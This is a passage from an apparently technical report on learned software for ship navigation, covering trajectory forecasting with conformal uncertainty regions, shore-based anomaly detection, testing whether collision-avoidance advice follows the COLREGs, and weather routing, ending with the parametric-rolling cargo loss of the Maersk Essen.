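Here *x* is what both ships have done so far, *y* is the other ship's future path, and do(*u*) means that own ship makes manoeuvre *u* regardless of what officers usually did in that situation. The two probabilities are equal if the other ship ignores what own ship does, which is reasonable to assume when the ships are ten miles apart but not when they are two miles apart.

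*Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) predicts the tracks of neighbouring ships together, using data from the Gulf of St Lawrence, and then calculates collision risk from those tracks. Predicting them together should make the tracks more realistic. But if they already include the usual avoiding turn, the calculated risk will be too low when one of the ships still has to make that turn.

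Researchers on self-driving cars have studied this problem for longer. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) uses "dynamics gap" for the difference between recorded traffic and real traffic, which reacts to a new plan. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, connected several forecasting models to software that planned a simulated car's path. More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters did as well or better. It also mattered how consistent the forecasts were from one moment to the next. But the other simulated road users only replayed recorded movements, so the study did not test how they would have reacted.

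*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans a path through a crowd, simulates how people would respond to it, measures how wrong its forecasts then are, and plans again with a new safety margin. A ship could do the same, but the reliability of its margin would depend on how realistically it simulated the officers on other ships. If the simulated officers all follow the rules, the margin will be too small for an encounter with a ship whose officer is asleep.

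### What a 95 per cent region guarantees

A forecast that cannot be exact should at least include an estimate of its uncertainty. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 95 per cent of the regions it labels "95 per cent" contain the ship.

Conformal prediction is a way to draw such regions around the output of any model. The developer takes *n* past forecasts that played no part in training, measures how far each was from the ship's true position, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate *α*, the radius of the region is

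$$q = S_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where *S*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 past forecasts and a failure rate of 5 per cent, *k* is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 400 metres, the system draws a 400-metre circle around each new forecast. The reasoning is simple. If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 190.

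Jurkus and colleagues compared several kinds of region, all at a nominal 95 per cent level, on 8,984 tracks near Bornholm. Conformal regions contained the most tracks. Ordinary confidence intervals, calculated from the spread of 20 models, contained no complete track. Such an interval shows where the models' average probably lies, and that average can be wrong even when all 20 models agree.

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on robot control, explains that the conformal guarantee applies to one moment at a time. A 20-minute forecast in one-minute steps therefore has 20 chances to fail. The simplest way to guarantee the whole path at 95 per cent is to set each step at 99.75 per cent, which requires at least 399 past forecasts and gives larger circles.

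The guarantee is also an average over all traffic. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states that it is "not conditional on a scene". In the example where 2 per cent of ships turn, a region with a radius of 0.1 miles contains every straight track and no turning one. The region is right 98 per cent of the time, which satisfies the 95 per cent guarantee, but it fails whenever a ship turns. Developers can calculate separate regions for harder situations, but only if the system can identify them beforehand. It can detect that two ships are on crossing courses, but not that one of them is about to turn the wrong way.

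Finally, the new case must come from the same mix as the old ones. Wars, new routes and standstills like those MarineLink's *The End of Predictable Shipping* (2026) reports in the Strait of Hormuz can change that mix within days. If the share of turning ships rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the 0.1-mile region contains the ship only 80 per cent of the time, although the display still shows 95 per cent.

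Some methods widen the regions after each miss. According to Huang and colleagues, these reach the target rate only in the long run, so they are little help in an encounter that lasts 16 minutes. A runtime monitor could help sooner by checking old forecasts. If a system has made 40 ten-minute forecasts for different ships at the 95 per cent level, about two should have missed. If the errors were independent, eight misses would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The system could then return to straight-line forecasts and alert the officer.

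Jurkus and colleagues also tried their method on a real accident, the collision of the cargo ships *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Hoej* near Bornholm at about 02:27 on 13 December 2021, in fog and darkness. From a forecast made at 02:24, the conformal regions gave a risk score of nearly 40 per cent within five minutes, but about three minutes before a collision is very late for two cargo ships. The ordinary formula could have warned them earlier. Applied to the positions at 01:51, it gave a CPA of 0.53 nautical miles at about 02:26. With limits of 1 mile and 12 minutes, a standard alarm would have sounded at around 02:14 if the ships had held those courses.

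The risk score is the area where the two ships' regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, not a probability of collision. Two circles with centres 500 metres apart and radii of 250 metres score zero. If the forecasts become less certain and the radii grow to 1 kilometre, the score rises to 52 per cent, even though the ships are not forecast to pass any closer. A single collision also can't show how often harmless encounters would produce the same score.

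### Watching for trouble from shore

Traffic services and coastguards have more time than an officer, but far more ships to watch. A traffic service follows the ships in a busy area and warns them by radio. Anomaly detection software learns what normal traffic looks like and alerts the operator to anything improbable. What counts as normal depends on the location, since 3 knots is ordinary in an anchorage but alarming in a traffic lane.

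In *GeoTrackNet*, Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to estimate how probable each part of a track is, and set a separate alert threshold for each small area of sea. *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet* (Nguyen, Simonin and colleagues, 2020) describes a rare case in which professional traffic monitors reviewed the system's alerts, off Ushant in north-west France.

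Several of the alerts had innocent explanations. One ship had gone to sea and turned back, probably to test repairs made in Brest. Others had slowed in a 30-knot headwind, but the model had no wind data. A more useful alert showed a ship slowing near the edge of a zone with stricter emission rules, probably to change fuel. The experts considered this worth reporting because an engine that fails to restart could leave the ship drifting in the lane. But the software missed ships that crossed the traffic lanes and entered the zone separating them, apparently because it had too few tracks there to learn from. A fixed rule that checks positions against the chart would catch those ships easily.

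The review gives no rate of false alarms or missed events, and such rates are hard to measure. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports a lack of public AIS data with labelled anomalies, and notes that expert labels are expensive and subjective. It proposes creating artificial anomalies. These can help check that software works at all, but a detector could learn to find artificial anomalies and still miss real ones. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a composite quality score that needs no labels, but without a list of real events, no score can show how many a detector missed.

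The workload from false alerts is easier to estimate. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's Danish data contained 13,892 tracks for 1 May 2026. Software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce 139 false alerts, or almost six an hour. If ten ships that day really needed attention and the software found nine, only about one alert in 16 would be correct.

Gaps in ships' AIS signals add to the workload. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that Pole Star, which sells ship-tracking services, counted 266,119 such gaps worldwide between January and May 2026, or more than 1,700 a day. The company rated fewer than 2 per cent of the ships it analysed as high risk, so most gaps are unlikely to justify sending a patrol boat.

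Shore monitoring can still be valuable when the question is specific and nobody needs an answer within minutes. Grist's *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters* describes how tracking data and satellite analysis revealed 14 longline fishing vessels in a protected area off Panama where fishing was prohibited. Investigators used the analysis to build cases that led to the largest illegal-fishing seizure in the country's protected waters. They had a clear rule to enforce and time to check the evidence, whereas a traffic operator alerted to two converging ships has less time and a less clear rule to apply.

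Coastguards could evaluate these systems with records they already have. A supplier would run its software on a year of archived traffic as if it were live, without seeing the coastguard's incident log. The coastguard would then count how many logged emergencies the software flagged before anyone called for help, and how many alerts an hour the operators would have had to check. The test would miss incidents that nobody logged, but a station could use it to decide whether the earlier warnings were worth the extra work.

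### Testing the rare encounters

A fair test for use on the bridge should select encounters instead of tracks. Bouzidi and colleagues offer a suitable method for two vehicles whose paths cross. They calculate how long each will take to reach the crossing point and choose cases where the difference is small. In the crossing example, both ships are 4 miles from the crossing point and travelling at 15 knots, so the difference is zero.

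The organisers would apply this rule to archives from several coasts, including some from coasts where the supplier had no training data and some recorded during a disruption. They would have to choose encounters using only what was known when the forecast began, because choosing them by outcome would reveal part of what the models are meant to predict. Suppliers would submit their finished models before seeing the data.

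Each model would then forecast one ship's path 12, 6 and 3 minutes before the closest approach. The organisers would combine this forecast with the other ship's recorded track to calculate a passing distance. They would count how often a model forecast a safe distance but the ships passed closer, and how often it gave a needless warning. They would test the CPA formula on the same encounters. They should report results separately for ships that held course, turned early, turned late or turned the wrong way.

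The archives are probably large enough for this, though it may take several countries' archives together. As with the boat detector, 59 independent successes without a failure would support a success rate of at least 95 per cent. If one selected encounter in 500 involved a wrong turn, the organisers would need about 30,000 encounters to find 59 such cases.

Recorded encounters can't show what happens when software acts on the forecasts, so the organisers would need bridge simulators in which real officers steer the other ships, some instructed to respond late or not at all. The same avoidance software would use learned forecasts in half the runs and straight-line forecasts in the other half. If the learned forecasts led to fewer dangerous passes without many more needless turns, suppliers would have good evidence that these forecasts make ships safer. If they helped only in waters the model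 had trained on, they would still be worth using there, provided the display switched to straight-line forecasts elsewhere.

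## Whether advice can be shown to follow the collision rules

A forecast helps the officer work out where another ship will go, but the COLREGs determine which of the two should give way. A turn that looks safe on the screen can still cause a collision if it breaks those rules, because the other officer may be turning the same way. Suppliers therefore want to show that their advice complies. They can show this fairly well for two ships in clear weather, but much less convincingly for three. Some of the rules also depend on a seafarer's judgement, which is very hard to test by calculation.

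### What the rules require

The current text of the collision rules is in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), a US government handbook for mariners. Some rules apply in any visibility. A ship must keep a lookout by sight, hearing and "all available means". It must also keep a safe speed, which depends on visibility, traffic, the depth of water, the limits of its radar, and how quickly it can turn and stop. An officer who has any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does. An approaching ship's steady compass bearing counts as a risk of collision, but a very large ship or one at close range can be dangerous even when its bearing changes.

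The other main duties depend on how the ships meet:

| Situation | Required action | What software has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam | The overtaking ship keeps clear until it is well past | Which rule applies when the angle is close to the limit |
| Head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both ships turn to starboard | How close to opposite is "nearly" |
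| Crossing | The ship with the other on its starboard side gives way and avoids passing ahead | How early to act, and how far to turn |
| Standing on, while the other ship gives way | Hold course and speed, but act if the other ship does not | When the other ship's failure has become "apparent" |
| Restricted visibility, ships not in sight of each other | Both ships act, and generally avoid turning to port for a ship ahead | Whether the two crews can see each other |

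The last row is hard to apply for software that relies on radar and AIS, because ships are "in sight" only when one crew can see the other ship by eye. In fog, the westbound ship in the earlier crossing example loses its duty to hold course and must act too. Software that misjudges the visibility will therefore apply the wrong rule even if its track of the other ship is accurate. An outdated AIS status can also lead it to apply the wrong rule, because most powered ships must keep clear of vessels that are fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre.

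In clear weather, the crossing example is simple at first, because only the northbound ship has to give way. Both ships make 15 knots, so if the northbound ship turns by an angle *θ* when they are a distance *R* apart, they will pass at

$$\mathrm{CPA} = R\,\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

ignoring the time it takes to turn. At the start, *R* is 5.66 nautical miles. A turn of 10 degrees to starboard gives a passing distance of 0.5 miles, 20 degrees gives 1.0, and 40 degrees gives 1.9. If the officer waits eight minutes, each distance halves.

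A 40-degree turn to port also gives 1.9 miles, but it takes the northbound ship across the other's bow, which it should avoid under the rule. Software that scored only the passing distance would rate the two turns equally.

Choosing between a turn of 20 degrees and one of 40 is harder because the relevant requirements have no numerical thresholds. The officer must take "early and substantial" action, where "substantial" means large enough for the other crew to notice. The officer must also act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and the ships must pass at a "safe distance".

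### A third ship

If another ship is half a mile east of the northbound ship and half a mile behind it, heading north at 20 knots, it is overtaking and must keep clear. The northbound ship must hold its course and speed, but it must also give way to the westbound ship. If it makes the 40-degree turn to starboard at once, it will come within about 80 metres of the overtaking ship in just over three minutes.

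The officer could wait eight minutes, by which time the overtaking ship would be slightly ahead and a 40-degree turn would clear it by just under half a mile and the westbound ship by 1.0 mile. This is sensible, but it uses half the available time, and an investigator might later say that the turn was not early. The overtaking ship is also on course to pass within 0.1 miles of the westbound ship and must give way to it. It may turn to starboard first and make room, or it may wait to see what the northbound ship does.

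*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty using a ship that must give way to one vessel and hold course for another. The COLREGs set out duties between pairs of ships. They put avoiding immediate danger above strict compliance, but they do not rank these two duties against each other. Many developers rank giving way higher. This is reasonable, but the rules do not require it, so two suppliers could choose differently and both claim to comply.

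### Three ways to choose a manoeuvre

One approach is to search many possible manoeuvres for the best one, as the software in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* does. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, search over velocities instead of tracks, to save computing time. For each nearby ship, they calculate the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if both ships kept going. The software then picks the permitted velocity **v** that is closest to the planned one:

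$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{planned}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\mathbf{v} \le \mathbf{b}$$

Each row of the inequality rules out some velocities. Where the COLREGs require a turn to starboard, for example, a row rules out passing on the wrong side. The software enlarges the forbidden sets to allow for errors in the other ship's position and speed. It also covers shallow areas with circles, which it treats as stationary obstacles. In two examples, the circles covered about 30 per cent more area than the shoals. This overestimate is cautious in open water, but it could close off a narrow channel.

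If no velocity is left, the software tells the ship to stop. This is a poor last resort for a large ship, which can need miles to stop, according to New Atlas' *AI co-pilot uses machine learning to reduce deadly sea collisions*. In the three-ship example, slowing down would also break the duty to hold speed for the overtaking ship.

Patil and colleagues report two simulated encounters, one with an oncoming ship and one with both an oncoming and a crossing ship. The software took less than 6 milliseconds for each decision and kept at least 552 metres from the other ship in the first run and 597 metres from the others in the second. These results show that the method can work, but the study did not compare it with another method or report how often it broke the rules. Software that failed in three out of four encounters would still pass two random ones about 6 per cent of the time. The ships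 in the head-on run started only five minutes from meeting, so the run could not show whether the software acts early. Many officers would not consider 552 metres (0.3 nautical miles) a safe distance in open water.

Another approach is reinforcement learning, which trains software by scoring its actions. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) gave their software 3 points for reaching its destination and took away 6 for breaking a collision rule, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way. A trained network decides quickly because the heavy computation is done during training. But when everything is combined into a single score, rewards for progress can offset penalties for bad behaviour. Lercher and colleagues add that changing one weight in such a score can alter the behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

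A designer can also have ordinary code check a learned component's suggestions against written rules. If the network suggests a turn that breaks a rule, the code rejects it and substitutes a safer one. Müller and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard for real use. It can guarantee compliance only with the rules written into it, and only if its information about the other ships is right. If the code is too cautious, it may reject so many suggestions that the network adds little.

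Smart-Sea, the Texas A&M prototype, broadly follows this third design, with written rules around its learned radar classifier. According to New Atlas, it works out the manoeuvre using a modified version of the velocity method, a risk model and a tiered set of decision rules. Texas A&M Engineering's *Avoiding marine collisions with SMART-SEA* (2025) explains that former seafarers helped the team define when to yield and how far to turn.

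There is little public evidence of how well this advice follows the COLREGs. New Atlas reports that the system detects moving objects, but the university mentions only stationary ones, and the American Society of Naval Engineers' *SMART-SEA* page describes a system for avoiding offshore structures. Avoiding a platform does not test the rules on crossing or overtaking. The university's account of its preliminary data gives no counts of encounters, missed objects or bad recommendations.

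Because the advice depends on the officer's experience, a test would have to cover the advice a beginner and a veteran would each get in the same encounter.

### Writing a rule as a formula

To check thousands of simulated encounters, engineers need a rule that a computer can apply. They often use temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Müller and colleagues' rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is roughly as follows, with times in seconds from the start of the encounter:

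$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{encounter lasts } 60 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,135]}\,(\text{turned} \ge 20^\circ) \,\wedge\, \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,210]}\,(\text{no longer on a collision course})\Big)$$

**G** means "always", and **F** means "at some moment in this interval". An encounter begins when the ships are on course to pass within 1,800 metres of each other and are less than about seven minutes apart at their closing speed. If the encounter lasts a minute, the ship must have turned at least 20 degrees to starboard by two and a quarter minutes and be clear of the collision course by three and a half.

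These numbers replace "early", "substantial" and "safe distance", and they are open to dispute. In the crossing example, the formula requires nothing for the first nine minutes. If the northbound ship turned then, it would need to turn about 46 degrees to pass 1,800 metres away. If it waited until the last moment the formula allows, it would need to turn about 71 degrees. Software could therefore satisfy the formula every time and still leave the officer watching a collision course develop for nine minutes. A limit longer than seven minutes would fix this example, but in a busy strait it would require turns for ships that no officer would worry about yet.

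Researchers also disagree about the angle at which a head-on meeting becomes a crossing. Patil and colleagues use 5 degrees either side of the bow and note that others have used 15. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 10. A ship approaching from 8 degrees to port on a nearly opposite course is therefore crossing under the 5-degree limit, so own ship holds its course, but meeting head-on under the 10-degree limit, so own ship must turn. Under the COLREGs, an officer in doubt must assume a head-on meeting, so the wider limit seems safer here. IMO could settle on one limit for testing.

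A formula can also measure how narrowly a ship passed or failed. If a ship turns 15 degrees when it should have turned 20, and can turn 0.86 degrees a second, it is about six seconds short. Falsification uses this margin to search for failures. A program picks starting positions and a series of movements for the other ship, simulates the encounter and calculates the margin. It then changes the movements to make the margin smaller, and stops when the tested ship breaks the rule or after 320 attempts. The other ship has to obey the rules, so that any violation is the fault of the software under test.

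Müller and colleagues used these failures for training. They trained a baseline version of their software on random encounters and three other versions on encounters found by falsification, using a different search method for each. They repeated the training ten times and tested the trained versions on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 difficult ones. Every encounter involved two ships.

| Result | Trained on random encounters | Trained on failures |
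|---|---|---|
| Random tests in which a rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Rule broken when it applied, random tests | 21.7% | 10.0–10.8% |
| Rule broken when it applied, difficult tests | 64.1% | 26.7–28.3% |
| Destination reached, random tests | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

Training on failures halved the violation rate in the random tests. Those tests were fair to the baseline because the team had tuned the training settings for it. The difficult tests were less fair because they came from the same pool of failures that the other three versions had trained on.

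The versions trained on failures improved, but they reached their destination within the 20-minute simulation much less often, partly because they made larger turns. An officer who received such advice might soon start to ignore it. A violation rate of 10 per cent is also far too high for use on a ship's bridge, especially as it was measured in a simulator that supplied the other ship's exact position.

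The way a supplier calculates compliance can hide most of these violations. In nearly four-fifths of the random tests, the baseline never met a situation where a rule applied, and Müller and colleagues' overall figure counts these runs as compliant. By that measure, the baseline's compliance was 95.7 per cent and the other versions' was between 96.3 and 96.6. A supplier could truthfully advertise 96 per cent compliance for software that broke the rule in more than one in five of the encounters where it applied. A classification society should therefore ask for violations per encounter in which a rule applied, and how often the software avoided such encounters altogether, because an early turn that prevents one may be good seamanship.

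### Simulated ships and real ones

Suppliers can simulate encounters that would be too dangerous to test at sea, but there are too many to run them all. If a tester varies the other ship's bearing and course in steps of 10 degrees and tries five speeds, there are 6,480 possible encounters. Adding a third ship with the same options raises the number to about 42 million. Falsification concentrates on the difficult encounters, but a search that finds no violation may have missed one.

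The behaviour of the simulated ships matters as much as their number. In Müller and colleagues' tests, the other ship always obeyed the rules, and the software's ship always had to give way or, in a head-on meeting, share the duty to turn. The hard part of a stand-on ship's duty is recognising when the other ship is not going to act, so a simulator that tests advice to stand-on ships needs some ships that break the rules.

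Software tested against a good mix of simulated ships may still behave differently at sea. Dietrich and colleagues studied this in a wave basin, where a one-metre model tug had to avoid a 2.6-metre model drillship. They used about 100 runs to measure how waves and other disturbances affected a model's motion, and added these effects to their simulator. In 58 of 60 later runs with waves, the disturbances stayed within the assumed range.

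They then compared three ways of deciding when the tug should turn. The first used the TCPA and the other ship's relative position, the second applied a temporal logic formula to a single predicted track, and the third applied the formula to the whole region that the other ship might reach. In head-on encounters with waves, the single-track method missed two of eight encounters, and three ended in a collision. The TCPA method missed one of ten, and one ended in a collision. The region method missed none of eight and had no collisions. The formula was more precise than the TCPA rule, but it did worse when it ignored uncertainty.

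The comparison between the region method and TCPA is much less conclusive. Across all conditions, the region method had no collisions in 40 encounters and TCPA had one in 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, TCPA triggered sooner in three of the four conditions, although Dietrich and colleagues claim that their method consistently detects encounters earlier. They regard some of the TCPA triggers as premature. The basin's cameras measured positions almost perfectly, and the predictions reached only 2.5 seconds ahead, so the results are a weak guide to full-size ships that use radar and AIS.

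Trials on real ships could provide better evidence. The European project SafeNav developed an advisory system for the officer of the watch and tested it in full bridge simulators and on vessels, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. The most useful measure is how often the system gives the same advice in the same encounter in both settings. If the simulator supplies perfect tracks from the start, but a real radar takes its permitted three minutes to produce a prediction, the software might recommend a turn 12 minutes before a collision in the simulator but only 9 minutes before at sea.

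### Whether seamanship can be scored

Mariners can object that a computer cannot certify compliance, because compliance is a judgement about everything that was happening at the time. Rule 2 supports this objection. It holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case, and it allows them to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. One good officer might slow down for a fishing fleet ahead long before any formula applied, while another might make a large turn instead, and both could be right.

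Lercher and colleagues' results give this objection some support. In one simulated encounter, each of three ships could choose from 41 tracks. Even under a simplified version of the law, the researchers found 102 acceptable combinations of tracks, in which no ship could comply better by changing its own track alone. A test that accepted only one "correct" turn would therefore reject a great deal of lawful behaviour.

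Engineers can reply that instructors already mark people on this kind of judgement. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a system that presents students with realistic encounters. The student identifies the dangerous ship, reports the distance and time of its closest approach, names the rule that applies and recommends an action. An instructor could set the same exercises for software. Passing them would be a sensible minimum, but the results might be most of the evidence for the software, whereas a student who passes will also learn at sea under experienced officers.

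A formula can be useful without defining good seamanship, because it can still catch advice that is plainly wrong. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* notes that explicit rules also make it easier for a reviewer to see why the software chose a manoeuvre, but it lists interpreting the COLREGs among the continuing challenges.

Lercher and colleagues have done the most to make such decisions reviewable. They rank avoiding a collision above every other duty but, like the COLREGs, do not rank giving way against holding course. For each duty that a ship breaks, their software checks whether the ship could have kept it without doing worse on a duty that is more important or unranked against it. In seven simulated encounters with two to four ships, no ships collided, and the 13 duties they broke were all unavoidable by this test. In a conflict between crossing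 and overtaking like the earlier one, the ships met every duty to give way and broke two duties to hold course. An investigator could follow that reasoning, which would be very hard with a single score from a neural network.

The method is not ready for use on a ship's bridge. Each ship chooses from a fixed list of tracks, so a rule violation that looks unavoidable might be avoidable with a longer list. The ships also agree on their tracks by exchanging messages before the encounter begins. A fishing boat without the software could not take part, and an officer under pressure might not keep to the agreed track.

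Experienced officers could judge what the formulas leave out. A supplier could show a panel of them a set of encounters, some with the software's manoeuvre and some with an officer's, without revealing which was which. The panel would mark each manoeuvre as acceptable or not, and the organisers would record how often its members disagreed. If the panel rejected the software's manoeuvres no more often than the officers', and the software also passed the formal tests, a flag administration would have good grounds to accept its advice in encounters of that kind.

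A demonstration that advice follows the collision rules could start with two ships in clear weather and open water, where the rules are most definite. When a third ship creates a conflict, the display should show which duty the recommended turn would break. The officer could then decide whether to make the turn anyway, slow down or call the other ships by radio.

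## When route optimisation becomes a safety decision

Collision advice covers the next few minutes, whereas weather routing uses forecasts of wind, waves and currents to choose a ship's track and speeds for an ocean voyage of days or weeks. Companies buy it mainly to save fuel and arrive on time. Using learned software for this can still carry safety risks, even though nobody has to act within minutes and the master approves the plan. In January 2021, a container ship on a course recommended by a routing service lost 689 containers in seas that its crew considered normal.

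### From a forecast to a route

Routing software starts with a forecast of wind and waves across the ocean at intervals of a few hours. A model of the ship estimates how much fuel the ship would burn at a given speed in those conditions. The software then compares many combinations of track and speed and, among those that arrive on time, picks the one that burns the least fuel. When a new forecast comes in, it can repeat the search from the ship's current position.

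Learned models can now do the first two jobs. The search is usually conventional optimisation. *BERS* (Precioso, Suárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from the great circle, the shortest line between the ports. It generates hundreds of smooth curves around that line, moves towards the best ones over many rounds, and then adjusts the waypoints of the best curve one by one. In a comparison of ten teams' programs, it came within 1.1 per cent of the winner's energy use.

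It is less clear how much fuel routing saves in practice, because none of the following figures is an independent measurement at sea. Precioso and colleagues quote an IMO estimate of 0 to 5 per cent, and more recent figures of 4 to 7 per cent when the software also adjusts speed and arrival time. According to Reiner, the supplier NAPA reported savings of up to 7.1 per cent in trials in February 2026. A simulation of ships slowing down to arrive just as a berth became free gave savings of 6.45 to 7.39 per cent.

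Precioso and colleagues' simulation gave average savings of 23 to 59 per cent over 366 departures on each of two ocean routes, but these figures are a poor guide to ordinary shipping. The simulated ship could use rigid sails, and without them the range was 23 to 34 per cent. The software planned with the weather that actually occurred in 2024, which no forecaster could have supplied. The comparison ship kept to the great circle whatever the weather, which few masters would do, and on one departure it spent 86 hours in waves above 7 metres. A fairer trial would compare the route the software planned from the forecast available on the day with the route an experienced master chose from the same forecast.

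### A fuel model with no storms in its data

A ship can't sail two routes through the same weather, so someone has to calculate how much fuel it would have used on the route not taken. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, show how easily a machine learning model of fuel use can look more accurate than it is. They used 3.88 million one-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker and scored each model by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always using the average.

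Two popular kinds of model built from decision trees scored 0.99 and 0.98 when tested on a random sample of records, but −0.36 and −0.10 when tested on records from the end of the period. With a random sample, as with video split by frame, almost every test record has a near-identical neighbour in the training data. In the final test on later data, a physics formula with only three fitted numbers beat the tree models, and simple linear models did better still.

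The tree models failed in a way that could be dangerous in bad weather. They predict by combining values from past records, so their predictions can't go much beyond the range of those records. In the final test, the icebreaker burned between about 230 and 1,150 litres an hour, but one model's predictions stayed roughly between 450 and 850. In a storm worse than any in its data, such a model would probably underestimate fuel use, and the search would rate the stormy route as using less fuel than it really would. The study covers one ship for less than a year, and more varied data might help the tree models.

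Storm data are hard to collect because ships avoid storms, and better routing makes such data scarcer. In Precioso and colleagues' simulation, ships on the great circle spent 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of their time in waves above 7 metres, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 per cent for ships on optimised routes. Over 6,000 hours at sea, that is 55 to 83 hours on the great circle and less than two hours on the optimised routes. A company that retrains its ship model on well-routed voyages will therefore have almost no data for the conditions in which an error matters most.

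### Where the storm will be, and how strong

AI weather models are now very good at predicting where a storm will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared them with the ensemble from ECMWF, the European weather centre. The ensemble is a set of about 50 physics-based forecasts that differ slightly to show the range of likely outcomes. Google DeepMind's FGN model forecast the storm's position better than the ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, and its older GenCast model did so for 78 per cent. The test covered only storms that formed, so it doesn't show how often the models would send ships on needless detours by forecasting storms that never form.

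Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent on average. If routing software has a wind limit of 20 metres per second, a forecast that is 10 per cent too weak shows a real wind of 22 as 19.8, which is within the limit. The ensembles' spread was also an unreliable measure of uncertainty.

Software can also lose useful information by averaging an ensemble of forecasts. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the physics-based forecasts split into separate clusters a few days ahead. An average position between two clusters could be where few forecasts put the storm, and a route that avoided it might lead the ship into one of the likelier tracks. Testing each candidate route against every forecast in the ensemble would be safer.

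*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned model reduced the error in wave height by about 10 per cent compared with ECMWF's physics-based system, equivalent to roughly an extra day of warning. The model underestimated the strongest winds but not the highest waves, partly because its training data included a correction for wind. It was less accurate near the edge of sea ice. The satellite comparison covered May to August 2024, so it missed the northern winter, when the North Atlantic and North Pacific are roughest.

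Uncertainty in the waves has received less attention. *SWADDL* (2026) describes probabilistic wave forecasting as largely unexplored, partly because running a conventional wave model many times takes so much computation. Learned models need little enough computation to make repeated runs practical. *SWR-Viz* (2025) proposes running a learned model on board, so that a ship with a poor internet connection does not have to wait for a new forecast from shore.

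### Slowing down into a dangerous roll

These forecasts are tested mainly on wave height, but a ship can roll violently in moderate waves if they arrive at the wrong interval. Every ship has a natural roll period, the time it takes to swing from one side to the other and back. A container ship is less stable with a wave crest amidships and more stable with a trough there. In parametric rolling, two waves pass during each roll, so the ship swings back upright with more force in the trough, then resists the next swing less on the crest, and the rolls keep growing. *Probabilistic response and rare events in Mathieu's equation under correlated parametric excitation* (2017) explains that this can happen even when the waves exert no direct rolling force, and that the effect is strongest when the waves are about as long as the ship.

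The interval between waves depends on the ship's speed. For waves of frequency *ω* from directly ahead, a ship moving at speed *U* meets them at the frequency

$$\omega_e = \omega + \frac{\omega^2 U}{g}, \qquad T_e = \frac{2\pi}{\omega_e}$$

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and *T*ₑ is the encounter period, the time between one wave and the next. Take waves of 0.5 radians per second, which in deep water are about 247 metres long, and a ship of similar length with a roll period of 21 seconds:

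| Speed | Encounter frequency | Encounter period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (19 knots) | 0.755 rad/s | 8.3 seconds |
| 4 m/s (8 knots) | 0.602 rad/s | 10.4 seconds |

Half the roll period is 10.5 seconds, so slowing down brings the ship almost exactly to the dangerous interval. Heavy rolling also requires high enough waves and a hull that does little to damp the motion. A fuel-saving program would recommend the same slowdown if the berth was not ready. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so in calm water the slower ship would use about 16 per cent as much fuel per mile. A program that limited only wave height would rate the slower plan as no more dangerous and much cheaper.

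When waves come from astern, the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus, so slowing down shortens the encounter period. The officer therefore can't rely on a simple rule of keeping the speed up.

### The *Maersk Essen*

The 366-metre *Maersk Essen* lost 689 containers on its way from Xiamen to Los Angeles. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Marine accident report on Maersk Essen's loss of cargo* (2022) examines the routing advice. The crew had asked the company Weathernews for a route with waves no higher than 5 metres. On 14 January, Weathernews advised the master to turn south and increase speed to 18 knots to avoid higher waves. The master turned but stayed at 10 to 11 knots, because no berth would be free for two weeks and the ship could run short of fresh water at anchor.

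Two days later, in a 6-metre swell from behind, the ship rolled to as much as 30 degrees. The crew's loading software had checked the container lashings for only 19 degrees. The board concluded that parametric rolling was the most likely cause.

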